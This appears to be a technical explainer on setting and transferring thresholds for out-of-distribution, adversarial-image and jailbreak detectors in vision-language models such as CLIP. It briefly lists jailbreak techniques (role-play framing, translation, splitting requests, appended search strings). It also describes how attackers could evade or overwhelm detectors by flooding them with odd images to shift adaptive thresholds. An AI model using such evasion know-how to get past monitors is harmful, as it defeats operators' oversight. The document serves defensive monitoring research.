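# Calibrating out-of-distribution and attack detector thresholds across datasets and attack types in vision-language models

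## What a detection threshold is and how it can fail on new data

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. Some, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, match images to text. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images, which brought each image's numbers close to those of its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence per possible label ("this is a photo of a heron"), and CLIP returns the label whose sentence has the numbers closest to the photograph's.

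Other vision-language models, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, generate text about an image. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) describes a design in which a shallow adaptor connects a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model by mapping image features into the language model's token space. Generative models can share image encoders with CLIP-like models, as Gemma and Qwen do with SigLIP 2, according to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026).

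Operators of either kind of model may want to run a detector alongside it, which is a program that inspects each input and flags those that should be refused or checked by hand. Detectors look for unknown kinds of images, images that someone has tampered with, or attempts to get around the model's safety training.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind absent from the data or label set behind the detector. For example, a phone app might use CLIP to name birds by comparing a photo with a list of species. Given a photo of a tree, CLIP still returns a bird, because it can only choose among the labels on the list. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses this mistake as its illustration. CLIP's training data presumably included plenty of trees, but the photo is OOD because it fits none of the class names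 the user supplied, which is how *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term for CLIP. That paper also mentions a case with more at stake, in which a self-driving car that encounters an unfamiliar scene should alert the driver and hand over control.

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misread it or misbehave. For example, a seller on a second-hand marketplace might edit the photo of a forbidden item so that buyers still see the item but the site's moderation model describes it as a garden chair. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which introduces a detector named SAEgis, cites an attack from earlier that year with a success rate near 100% against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

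A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. For example, a user who is refused instructions for breaking into a car might ask for the same steps as dialogue in a heist film. Attackers also translate requests into Zulu, split them into harmless-looking pieces, or append character strings found by a search algorithm. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve such families of attack. Jailbreaks and adversarial images overlap somewhat, since an adversarial image can work as a jailbreak.

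Benign inputs are those a detector should let through. These are in-distribution images for an OOD detector and ordinary requests, including oddly worded ones, for a jailbreak detector.

### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each input a single numerical score, with higher scores indicating more suspicious inputs. (Some CLIP-based scores run the other way and need their sign flipped.) The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold, τ. Whoever deploys the detector chooses τ using a calibration set, a collection of inputs meant to represent those the detector will receive in use. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs flagged, and the detection rate is the share of OOD or attack inputs flagged. Raising τ can lower either rate but cannot increase it.

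The usual rule for choosing τ needs only benign data. Pick a target false-alarm rate α, compute the score s(x) of every benign input x in the calibration set C, and put the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores:

τ = Quantile₁₋α { s(x) : x ∈ C }

With 200 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, ten scores lie above τ. SAEgis uses 100 clean images and a target of 2%, so two scores lie above its threshold. A threshold set by so few scores has sampling error even when the data distribution has not changed.

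The rule leaves attacks out because nobody knows in advance which attacks will come. As a result, it controls only the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of attacks that score above τ, and it can differ greatly from one attack to the next.

Calibration guarantees the target false-alarm rate only on the calibration images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* states that the procedure ensures false alarms on at most a share α of clean images, but for new images this is a prediction, which is reliable only if they resemble the calibration images. The realised false-alarm rate, which an evaluator measures on benign data not used to choose τ, can therefore differ from the target. Threshold transfer is the extent to which a threshold keeps its target false-alarm rate and its detection rate on new data.

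A few percentage points in the false-alarm rate matter because benign inputs usually far outnumber attacks. If a service receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 91% detection rate catches 910 attacks but also flags about 50,000 benign requests.

Papers more often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every value of τ, so the AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD or attack input scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

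Many OOD papers also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but they differ on which inputs count as positives. Ming and colleagues, like the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), count in-distribution images as positives. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images, which is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their FPR95 of 41% for texture photographs against a hundred-class subset of ImageNet means that the detector catches 59% of the texture photographs. Other papers count OOD inputs as positives. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), for example, FPR95 is the share of clean inputs that set off the alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies.

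Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions for which inputs count as positives, along with papers where the convention is not stated. The choice can change FPR95 a lot. If in-distribution scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, FPR95 is 25% with in-distribution inputs as positives and 61% with OOD inputs as positives. The terms "false-alarm rate" and "detection rate" avoid this ambiguity.

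### Calibrating a threshold is not calibrating a probability

In machine learning, "calibration" can also mean that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot that should succeed in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we group predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size.

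A classifier can make good decisions even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested WildGuard, a language model that labels prompts safe or harmful, on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

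Correcting the probabilities, in turn, does not improve the ordering of inputs. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, had vision-language models state their confidence in answers about medical images, then applied Platt scaling, which passes each confidence value through a logistic curve. On open-ended questions, the average calibration error of the mid-sized models fell from 0.419 to 0.042. AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not change, staying at 0.710 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The curve rises everywhere, so it preserves the ranking of answers, and AUROC depends only on that ranking.

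The same argument applies to a quantile threshold. If every score goes through a strictly increasing function and τ is recomputed from the new calibration scores, the detector flags the same inputs as before. Better-calibrated probabilities therefore will not correct such a threshold, and a threshold can meet its target with scores that are not probabilities. Probability calibration does matter if an operator flags everything above a fixed probability, such as 0.5, because rescaling then moves inputs across that cutoff. Recalibrating a threshold means choosing τ again on data from the new setting while leaving the score unchanged.

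### A worked example

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and attack scores with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. For a 5% target false positive rate, the quantile rule gives τ = 1.645, and 91% of attacks score above that. When both standard deviations are 1, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so here it is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98.

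Suppose the new images come from a different camera, and the detector scores all of them as slightly more anomalous. The table shows the effect of shifting the mean scores while τ stays at 1.645, and then the effect of recalibrating τ on new benign data.

| New data | Benign mean | Attack mean | AUROC | False alarms at old τ | Detection at old τ | Recalibrated τ | Detection after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
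| No change | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 5% | 91% | 1.645 | 91% |
| Both rise by 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 26% | 99% | 2.645 | 91% |
| Both fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.645 | 91% |
| Only benign scores rise by 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% | 2.645 | 64% |
| Only attack scores fall by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 1.645 | 26% |

When both populations rise, the distance between them stays at 3 and AUROC does not change, but the false-alarm rate is five times its target. In the service with a million daily requests, about 260,000 innocent users are flagged. When both populations fall, AUROC again stays at 0.98. An operator who watches only false alarms would see them nearly vanish and would not see that the share of attacks getting through had risen from 9% to 36%.

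*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) also adds the same amount to the scores of both classes, and that amount drops out of the AUROC formula. Pooling old and new data before computing AUROC does not help much either. An equal mixture of the unshifted data and the data whose scores rose by 1 gives an AUROC of 0.97.

### Three ways for a threshold to fail

The example separates three failures, which in real data often come mixed.

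*Benign scores rise.* More benign scores exceed τ, which pushes the false-alarm rate above its target. This can happen even if the average stays the same, because τ depends only on the upper tail. If the benign scores keep their mean of 0 but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14%.

*Scores fall.* Benign and attack scores sink together, τ is left too high, and attacks pass beneath it.

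*The score distributions overlap.* Attack inputs score much like benign ones, so no threshold separates them. In the last row of the table, catching 91% of attacks requires lowering τ to −0.355, which also flags 64% of benign inputs.

SAEgis ran into all three when its makers moved it between image domains and attacks.

Recalibration fixes the first two, provided the populations have moved together. It also brings the false-alarm rate back to target in the fourth row of the table, where only the benign scores have risen, but detection drops to 64% because the gap between benign and attack scores has narrowed. Recalibration changes nothing in the last row because the benign scores, and therefore the quantile, have not moved. A monitor that tracks false alarms would report a steady 5% while three in four attacks got through, so detecting this failure requires examples of the new attack.

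AUROC falls when the benign and attack populations overlap, so it gives some indication of whether a usable threshold exists, but not of whether the threshold in use is good. It can even be high when every threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate is useless. For example, if every attack scored higher than 92% of benign inputs and lower than the remaining 8%, AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of benign inputs would catch no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues report a jailbreak detector with an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of attacks against the language model Llama-3. At a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, it caught 0.2% of the attacks. If benign and attack scores had followed normal distributions of equal spread with the same AUROC, it would have caught about 63%.

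The usual way of testing OOD detectors hides the problem further. A benchmark typically pairs one in-distribution dataset with several OOD datasets and treats each pair as a separate task, so the threshold behind a reported figure may differ from pair to pair, whereas a deployed detector uses one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a single threshold with ODIN, an OOD detector for ordinary image classifiers, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They set τ for 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10. The detector then missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11% of those from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 51% of those from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Tuning the threshold on a separate OOD dataset reduced the misses on SVHN to 17% but raised the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%.

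That experiment kept the benign data fixed and changed only the OOD data. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.90, lower than for the other two sets but still respectable for the field. One can't tell from that figure that half of the house numbers would get through at the 5% setting.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose another measure, the area under the threshold curve, which averages the false-alarm and miss rates over all thresholds. Detectors do better on this measure when they leave a wide gap between the two populations, so that a slightly misplaced τ adds few errors. But it is also an average, and merely rescaling the scores changes it. They therefore recommend reporting it with both error rates at a single threshold that is the same for every OOD dataset and not tuned on any test set.

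Where the populations overlap, the score itself has to change. Byun and colleagues changed the score for their medical models by adding a second signal, an estimate of whether the answer had any basis in the image. This signal contained information that the confidence value lacked, so it could reorder the answers, and AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eight models.

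## Why a CLIP detector's threshold changes with the label set and the dataset

A common way to detect OOD images with CLIP is Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022. It needs only class names, with no training or example images, so a user can set it up for a new task by typing a new list of labels. But a new list also changes the scale of the scores, so a threshold chosen for the old list can be badly wrong.

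### How MCM scores an image

1. CLIP turns the image and a sentence for each of the K labels into lists of numbers, as it does when it classifies an image.
2. MCM computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between the image and each label i. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. A softmax converts the K similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1, and MCM keeps the largest:

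S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. A low T exaggerates the differences between similarities, and a high T flattens them. Ming and colleagues use T = 1 and report similar performance for values from 0.5 to 100.

A high MCM score means the image looks benign, so the detector flags an image when its score falls below τ. The idea is that an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to every label, whereas an in-distribution image matches one label better than the rest. The margin is small because CLIP's image-label similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

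### The number of labels sets the scale

Suppose a photo has a similarity of 0.30 to its best label and 0.20 to all the others. With K labels and a temperature of T = 1, its score is 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^−0.1), which is about 0.109 for 10 labels and 0.0011 for 1,000. The photo matches its best label equally well in both cases, but its score is lower with 1,000 labels because the softmax divides a total of 1 among more of them.

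| Labels | Lowest possible score (1/K) | Best 0.30, others 0.20 | Best 0.30, others 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.1094 | 0.1195 |
| 100 | 0.01000 | 0.01104 | 0.01219 |
| 1,000 | 0.001000 | 0.001105 | 0.001221 |

The last column is roughly the highest score one can expect from CLIP, so the ranges for the three lists don't even overlap.

Much smaller changes to the label list matter too. Ming and colleagues' threshold was about 0.011 for a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If a user keeps that threshold but deletes ten labels, the lowest possible score becomes 1/90, or 0.0111, so the detector accepts every image. If the user instead adds ten labels, an image passes only when its best similarity exceeds the others by about 0.19, which is nearly the full width of CLIP's usual range, compared with 0.10 for the original hundred labels.

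Multiplying the score by K fixes part of the problem. The example photo then scores 1.094, 1.104 and 1.105 on the three lists. At T = 1, the rescaled score is approximately 1 plus the gap between the best similarity and the average similarity, and that gap still depends on the labels. For example, on a list of 200 bird species, a photo of a heron might have a similarity of 0.30 to "heron" and 0.27 to each of the other birds, for a rescaled score of 1.03. On a list of 200 unrelated objects, a photo of something not on the list might have a similarity of 0.24 to the closest label and 0.20 to each of the others, for a score of 1.04. A threshold that accepts the heron on the first list would also accept the OOD photo on the second.

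A lower temperature weakens the effect of K. At T = 0.01, the example photo scores 0.9996 with 10 labels and 0.957 with 1,000. But the score also becomes very sensitive to the second-best label, and one competing label with a similarity of 0.29 would lower it to about 0.73. Ming and colleagues' proof that the softmax helps also requires a high enough temperature, above roughly 0.65 in their hundred-class experiment.

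Another option is to drop the softmax and use the highest cosine similarity as the score, which has no factor of 1/K. For the hundred-class subset, the threshold on this raw score was about 0.26. The raw score did about as well as MCM on car models and pet breeds. But on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it missed 69% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 43% for MCM.

### When the label list grows

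The raw score also depends on the list, but in the opposite direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Sekeh and Wisell, 2026) considers a detector that meets a series of environments, each with its own classes, and pools all the class names it has seen. Adding a name can raise an image's highest similarity but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the share of OOD images that the detector accepts cannot fall.

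By the same reasoning, false alarms can only fall or stay the same, so monitoring them would give an operator no warning. With the softmax, a new label that isn't the best match adds to the denominator and lowers the score, so false alarms tend to rise instead.

Sekeh and Wisell's formal result is about images from earlier environments, which they count as OOD even though the matching names are still in the pool. It isn't surprising that the detector accepts these images, and many users would want it to. But the argument that scores can only rise applies to any image.

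Their paper also ties the difficulty of detection to a "score gap", the average highest similarity of in-distribution images minus that of OOD images. If the gap is at least η and the variances of the two groups' scores add up to ν, AUROC is at least η²/(η² + ν). For example, a gap of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.76. The bound is loose, since normally distributed scores with the same gap and spread would give 0.96.

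The threshold in this guarantee is η/2 below the in-distribution average. Both the average and η vary with the dataset and the class names, so even in this idealised setting the user has to measure them again for each new task.

### Benchmarks choose a new threshold for each dataset

Published results mostly don't show these shifts. To compute FPR95, Ming and colleagues set τ from the scores of the in-distribution test images, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. They compute a new τ for each in-distribution dataset.

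With one CLIP model, MCM missed 0.3% of OOD images when the labels were ten ImageNet classes, 1.7% for pet breeds, 7% for bird species and 43% for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, averaged over four OOD datasets. The threshold must be above 0.1 for the ten-class list but can hardly exceed 0.0012 for the 1,000-class list, a difference of at least about 80 times. A user could expect these miss rates after collecting representative benign images for each task and refitting τ. A user with only the class names, which are all that MCM itself requires, has no images for refitting τ.

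*LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism, that OOD papers tend to avoid choosing a threshold, either by reporting AUROC or by relying on a validation set that may not exist in practice.

Newer benchmarks use harder images but don't fill this gap. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) scored detectors by AUROC alone. MCM reached 0.905 on the usual OOD datasets. It fell to 0.743 on a split of ImageNet that put closely related classes on opposite sides, with dalmatians in-distribution and Great Pyrenees dogs OOD. Adding images in other styles and of lower quality to both sides lowered it to 0.688. On satellite photographs of buildings and land use it was 0.528, which is so close to chance that no choice of τ can make the detector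 work well.

Those declines show that benign and OOD scores overlap more on harder data. The false-alarm rate at an old threshold depends on how far the benign scores moved, which the declines don't measure.

### False-alarm rates differ between classes

A threshold can fail even when the label list and the kind of image stay the same, because some classes score lower than others. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect in ordinary image classifiers, which learn a fixed set of classes from labelled examples. They set one threshold for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, then computed the rate for each predicted class. The detector in the table uses the classifier's largest output before the softmax.

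| Dataset | Classes | Lowest false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 0% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 0% | 16.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% | 27.1% |

The overall false-alarm rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by how often each class occurs. It changes when the mix of classes changes, even if the images within each class look the same as before, a situation statisticians call label shift. If the traffic sign with the highest false-alarm rate in the table made up half of the images on some route, the overall rate there would be at least 12%.

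Guarrera and colleagues simulated label shift on CIFAR-10 by drawing random class mixes for calibration and testing. The more the two mixes differed, the more widely the false-alarm rate varied around 5%. It typically deviated by only about one percentage point, because the false-alarm rates of CIFAR-10's classes are fairly similar. An attacker could cause a larger deviation, and overwhelm the operator with false alarms, by sending many images from a class with a high false-alarm rate.

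The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each predicted class, set at the same 5% target. On CIFAR-10, this brought every class's rate to between 5.0% and 5.1%. These rates were most likely measured on the same images used to set the thresholds, because with about 1,000 test images per class, chance alone would move each rate by around 0.7 points on fresh data.

The remedy raised the share of OOD images missed from 39% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and from 57% to 65% on ImageNet, though it lowered the share slightly on CIFAR-100. It also requires enough benign images of every class. With 20 images of a rare class, a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a single image.

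### Thresholds from class names

CLIP users often have no images of a class. Bendou and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the user names one class, such as "finch", and the system must accept or reject each image on its own. A softmax over a single label always returns 1, so they put a threshold on the raw cosine similarity instead.

Their simplest method takes the threshold with the best F1 score across 1,000 one-class tasks generated from ImageNet and applies it to six other datasets. It worked well on some and poorly on others, partly because an image's similarity to a class name depends on how broad the name is. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs arranged by taxonomy, images had higher similarities to narrow names than to broad ones such as "plants". A threshold that suits a narrow name can therefore reject many members of a broad class.

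The range of thresholds that worked also varied. It was wide for scene photographs and satellite images but narrow for textures and the broadest iNaturalist classes.

Bendou and colleagues then tried to derive a threshold for each task from the class name. They asked a large language model for ten objects that people might visually mistake for the target and averaged the text embeddings of their names. The threshold for an image is its similarity to this average, so if the target is "finch", the system accepts an image that is more similar to "finch" than to the average.

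On its own, comparing an image's similarity to the target with its similarity to the alternatives did much worse than the fixed threshold. The macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for accepting and rejecting, was 66.2 against 78.8. The comparison does worse because an image can resemble neither the target nor the alternatives. For example, the system would label a photo of a garden shed as a finch if its similarity was 0.15 to "finch" and 0.14 to the alternatives.

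Averaging the two thresholds solves this. If the fixed threshold were 0.25, the shed would need a similarity of (0.14 + 0.25)/2 = 0.195, and the system would reject it. The combined threshold scored 79.6, the best result, but only 0.8 points above the threshold borrowed from ImageNet. So a threshold on raw similarity carries over to some extent, at least on average. But the main experiments used equal numbers of target and other images, and F1 doesn't measure whether the false-alarm rate stayed near a chosen level.

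### Prompts, image quality and time

The wording around the class names also affects detection performance. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that compare an image with both in-distribution prompts and OOD prompts such as "an unrelated object". Rewording the prompts changed performance substantially and corrupting their text reduced it considerably, while common kinds of image noise had little effect.

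Rewording the prompts can also help. When Ming and colleagues used a larger CLIP model and averaged five templates, including "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", the share of OOD images missed on ImageNet fell from 38% to 35%. But changing the templates changes the text embeddings, and therefore every image's score. An operator who improves the prompts should therefore choose τ again, even if the images and labels stay the same.

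Lee and colleagues found that detectors withstand image noise, while Noda and colleagues found the drop for images in other styles. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Noda and colleagues changed more than noise and tested MCM on separating closely related classes, where benign and OOD scores were already close together.

Images also change gradually over time, as products are redesigned and cameras improve. Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, address this with a detector that keeps one threshold throughout. They set it at a percentile of the in-distribution scores in the first period and then adjust the score to fit the threshold. (Other methods leave the score alone and re-estimate the threshold from incoming data.)

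T-QPM scores captioned images by comparing both the image and its caption with the class names and with typical in-distribution images from the current time period. In every period, training adjusts the weights of two of these four comparisons. A penalty discourages changes in the share of in-distribution images on each side of the threshold.

This approach has two weaknesses. The penalty compares each period only with the one before, so small changes in the same direction can add up. Training also requires labelled in-distribution images from every period, and an operator who has those could use them to recalculate τ instead.

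Naiknaware and Sekeh tested T-QPM on CLEAR100, which sorts photographs of 100 classes into ten periods. When the OOD images came from COCO, a general image collection, T-QPM missed 17% of them in the second period and 21% in the eighth. MCM missed 31% and 39%.

The MCM figures are more uniform than separate measurements would normally be, which is a reason for caution. From the second period to the eighth, MCM's miss rate on CLEAR100 rises by exactly 8.2 percentage points against each of five OOD datasets, and switching to another CLIP model adds exactly 2 points in every case.

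The paper reports detection as AUROC and FPR95, and FPR95 uses a new threshold for each period. The results therefore show that T-QPM continued to separate benign from OOD images fairly well, but not what the fixed threshold's false-alarm rate was by the eighth period.

### Probability calibration carries over more easily

Research on calibrated probabilities is more encouraging. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models, including many versions of CLIP. The study used temperature scaling, which chooses the softmax temperature T that best fits the model's probabilities to the correct labels of a calibration set, and then measured the expected calibration error on other data.

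A temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs carried over well. With it, the vision-language models had an average calibration error of about 0.05, including on sketches and artistic renditions, compared with 0.15 for models trained only to classify images.

Fitted temperatures also helped when the label set changed. Temperatures fitted on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or on another dataset with 345 classes, reduced the error on ImageNet sketches and renditions. Fitting on broad categories helped with narrow ones, and vice versa. About 40 to 50 images were enough, even for tasks with 1,000 classes, most of which had no image in the calibration set.

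When Tu and colleagues had no real images, they used an image model to generate one image for each narrow class. This cut the error on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07, averaged over four label sets.

These experiments didn't test whether detection thresholds carry over in the same way. Every test image belonged to one of the labelled classes, so the calibration error measures whether the model is right as often as its confidence suggests, not how it responds to an image that fits no label.

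The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can also change between datasets even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on 95% of the benign images in one dataset and 50% confidence on the rest, and its accuracy in each group equals its confidence. A detector that flags images with confidence below 0.6 will flag 5% of them. On a harder dataset, the model has 90% confidence on 70% of the benign images and 50% on the rest, and its accuracy in each group again equals its confidence. The calibration error is zero on both datasets, but the same threshold now flags 30% of the benign images.

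Temperature scaling fits one number to all the calibration images, which helps explain why it needs so few, whereas a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of benign images. Calibration and MCM also use very different temperatures. If a photo has a similarity of 0.30 to one label and 0.20 to each of 99 others, a confidence of 90% requires a temperature of about 0.015, but MCM at T = 1 gives the photo a score of 0.011. A well-chosen calibration temperature is therefore little help in setting MCM's threshold.

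Tu and colleagues also tried two calibration methods with separate parameters for each class. These methods don't work on a new label set, because the new classes have no parameters. Class-wise thresholds have the same limitation.

Fifty images may be too few to recalibrate a threshold. If an operator sets τ at the third-lowest of 50 benign scores, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the actual rate will be between roughly 1.7% and 12% in nine cases out of ten. This range reflects sampling error alone, with new images drawn from the same distribution as the 50 and no change in labels, prompts or class mix.

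## Thresholds re-estimated from unlabelled incoming data

An operator who moves a CLIP detector to a new task may have no images to calibrate on, but unlabelled ones arrive as soon as people start using the system. Many recent detectors choose the threshold τ from the scores of these incoming images. They assume the scores form two groups, one benign and one OOD, and put τ between them. This requires no labelling, unlike some of the methods with statistical guarantees.

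The usual way to find the dividing point is Otsu's rule. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule comes from image processing, where it separates dark pixels from light ones.

### How the rule works

For a candidate threshold τ, let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of recent scores below and above τ, and let σ₀² and σ₁² be the variances within those two groups. Otsu's rule picks the τ that minimises

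w₀(τ) σ₀²(τ) + w₁(τ) σ₁²(τ)

At the best τ, the threshold lies halfway between the averages of the two groups.

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, brought this approach to CLIP, using MCM scores. For each new image, a detector of this kind does the following:

1. It adds the image's score to a queue of recent scores and drops the oldest if the queue is full. Cao and colleagues keep 512 scores.
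2. It tries a series of candidate thresholds and computes the variance within the two groups for each.
3. It sets τ to the candidate with the smallest result.
4. It flags the image if its score is on the OOD side of τ.

The right spacing for candidate thresholds depends on the label set. *TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier method OWTTT tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With 1,000 labels and a temperature of 1, all MCM scores lie between about 0.0010 and 0.0012, so none of those thresholds would separate them. *TTL* instead searches between the lowest and highest scores seen so far.

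### What happens when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD scores with mean 4, both with standard deviation 1, and the stream contains equal numbers of each. Otsu's rule puts the threshold τ at 2, so the detector flags 2.3% of benign inputs and misses 2.3% of OOD inputs. If a new camera raises all scores by 1, τ moves to 3 and the error rates stay the same, whereas they would change if the threshold were fixed.

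Without OOD inputs, the rule still divides the scores into two groups. The best place to cut a single normal distribution is in the middle, so τ is 0 and the detector flags half of all benign inputs.

The table shows what happens in between.

| OOD share of the stream | τ | Benign inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 20% | 1.90 | 2.9% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 1.67 | 4.7% | 99.0% |
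| 5% | 0.61 | 27% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 46% | almost 100% |
| None | 0.00 | 50% | – |

The false-alarm rate stays below 5% while at least a tenth of the inputs are OOD, but rises steeply as that share falls further. A small OOD group adds little to the total variance, even if it is far from the benign group, so when it is small enough, splitting the large benign group in two satisfies the rule better. A service where one request in a thousand is an attack would be near the bottom of the table, where the false-alarm rate is high.

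Ye and colleagues, and Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, print a variant of the rule that leaves out the weights w₀ and w₁ and adds the two variances. This variant gives the same thresholds for the equal mix and the benign-only stream, but it is more erratic in between. With 10% OOD inputs, τ rises to about 3.25 and the detector misses 23% of them. With 1%, τ falls to about −0.27 and the detector flags about 60% of benign inputs. With 5%, two thresholds are nearly tied, one of which flags 73% of benign inputs while the other misses 38% of OOD inputs. Chance variation in the queue could determine which one the rule selects.

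An operator cannot reliably detect the problem by checking how well the two groups fit the scores. The difference between the groups accounts for 81% of the variance in the equal mix. It accounts for 63% when a tenth of the inputs are OOD, where Otsu's rule works well, and for almost the same share, 64%, when none are, where the rule fails badly.

The rule also works poorly when there is more than one kind of OOD input. If half the inputs are benign, a quarter are OOD with scores around 4 and a quarter are OOD with scores around 12, the rule sets the threshold near 6.7. The detector then misses nearly all the OOD inputs around 4. An attacker could raise the threshold deliberately by flooding the system with obviously strange images.

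### A test without OOD images

Cao and colleagues tested the adaptive threshold on benign ImageNet images, with no OOD images in the stream. They counted an image as correct only if the detector let it through and CLIP then classified it correctly. Accuracy was 47.7%. CLIP alone classifies about 66% of ImageNet images correctly, according to Tang and colleagues' figures, so the detector must have flagged more than a quarter of the images that CLIP gets right.

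The full system, AdaND, uses the threshold to label incoming images as benign or OOD, trains a small classifier on those labels, and soon uses the classifier for detection instead. On the stream without OOD images, this lowered accuracy to 37.5%, presumably because the classifier was trained on many benign images mislabelled as OOD.

The remedy was to insert an image of random noise after every eight real images, so that the stream always contains some OOD inputs. Accuracy rose to 64.0%. On streams that already contained OOD images, the noise lowered the detection rate from 91.7% to 88.7%, which seems an acceptable loss. The noise helped much less when the threshold was used without the trained classifier, and accuracy reached only 50.1%. Perhaps MCM scores don't separate noise from photographs clearly enough.

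Cao and colleagues also compared the adaptive threshold with fixed ones from 0.1 to 0.9, and found that it did better on average across in-distribution datasets.

Unusually, these experiments measure errors at the adaptive threshold itself. The three 2026 systems below report AUROC and FPR95, neither of which measures the adaptive threshold's false-alarm rate. From here on, every share of missed OOD images is given at a 5% false-alarm rate.

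### Choosing which images to remember

In these systems, the adaptive threshold mainly determines what the detector learns from. The idea builds on NegLabel, which compares each image with the in-distribution class names and with thousands of "negative" words unrelated to those names. An image that resembles the negative words more closely than the class names is probably OOD.

The negative words may not match the incoming OOD images. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how AdaNeg, a 2024 detector, addresses this by storing the features of test images and using them to build negative examples that match the incoming data. AdaNeg selects these images using a fixed threshold.

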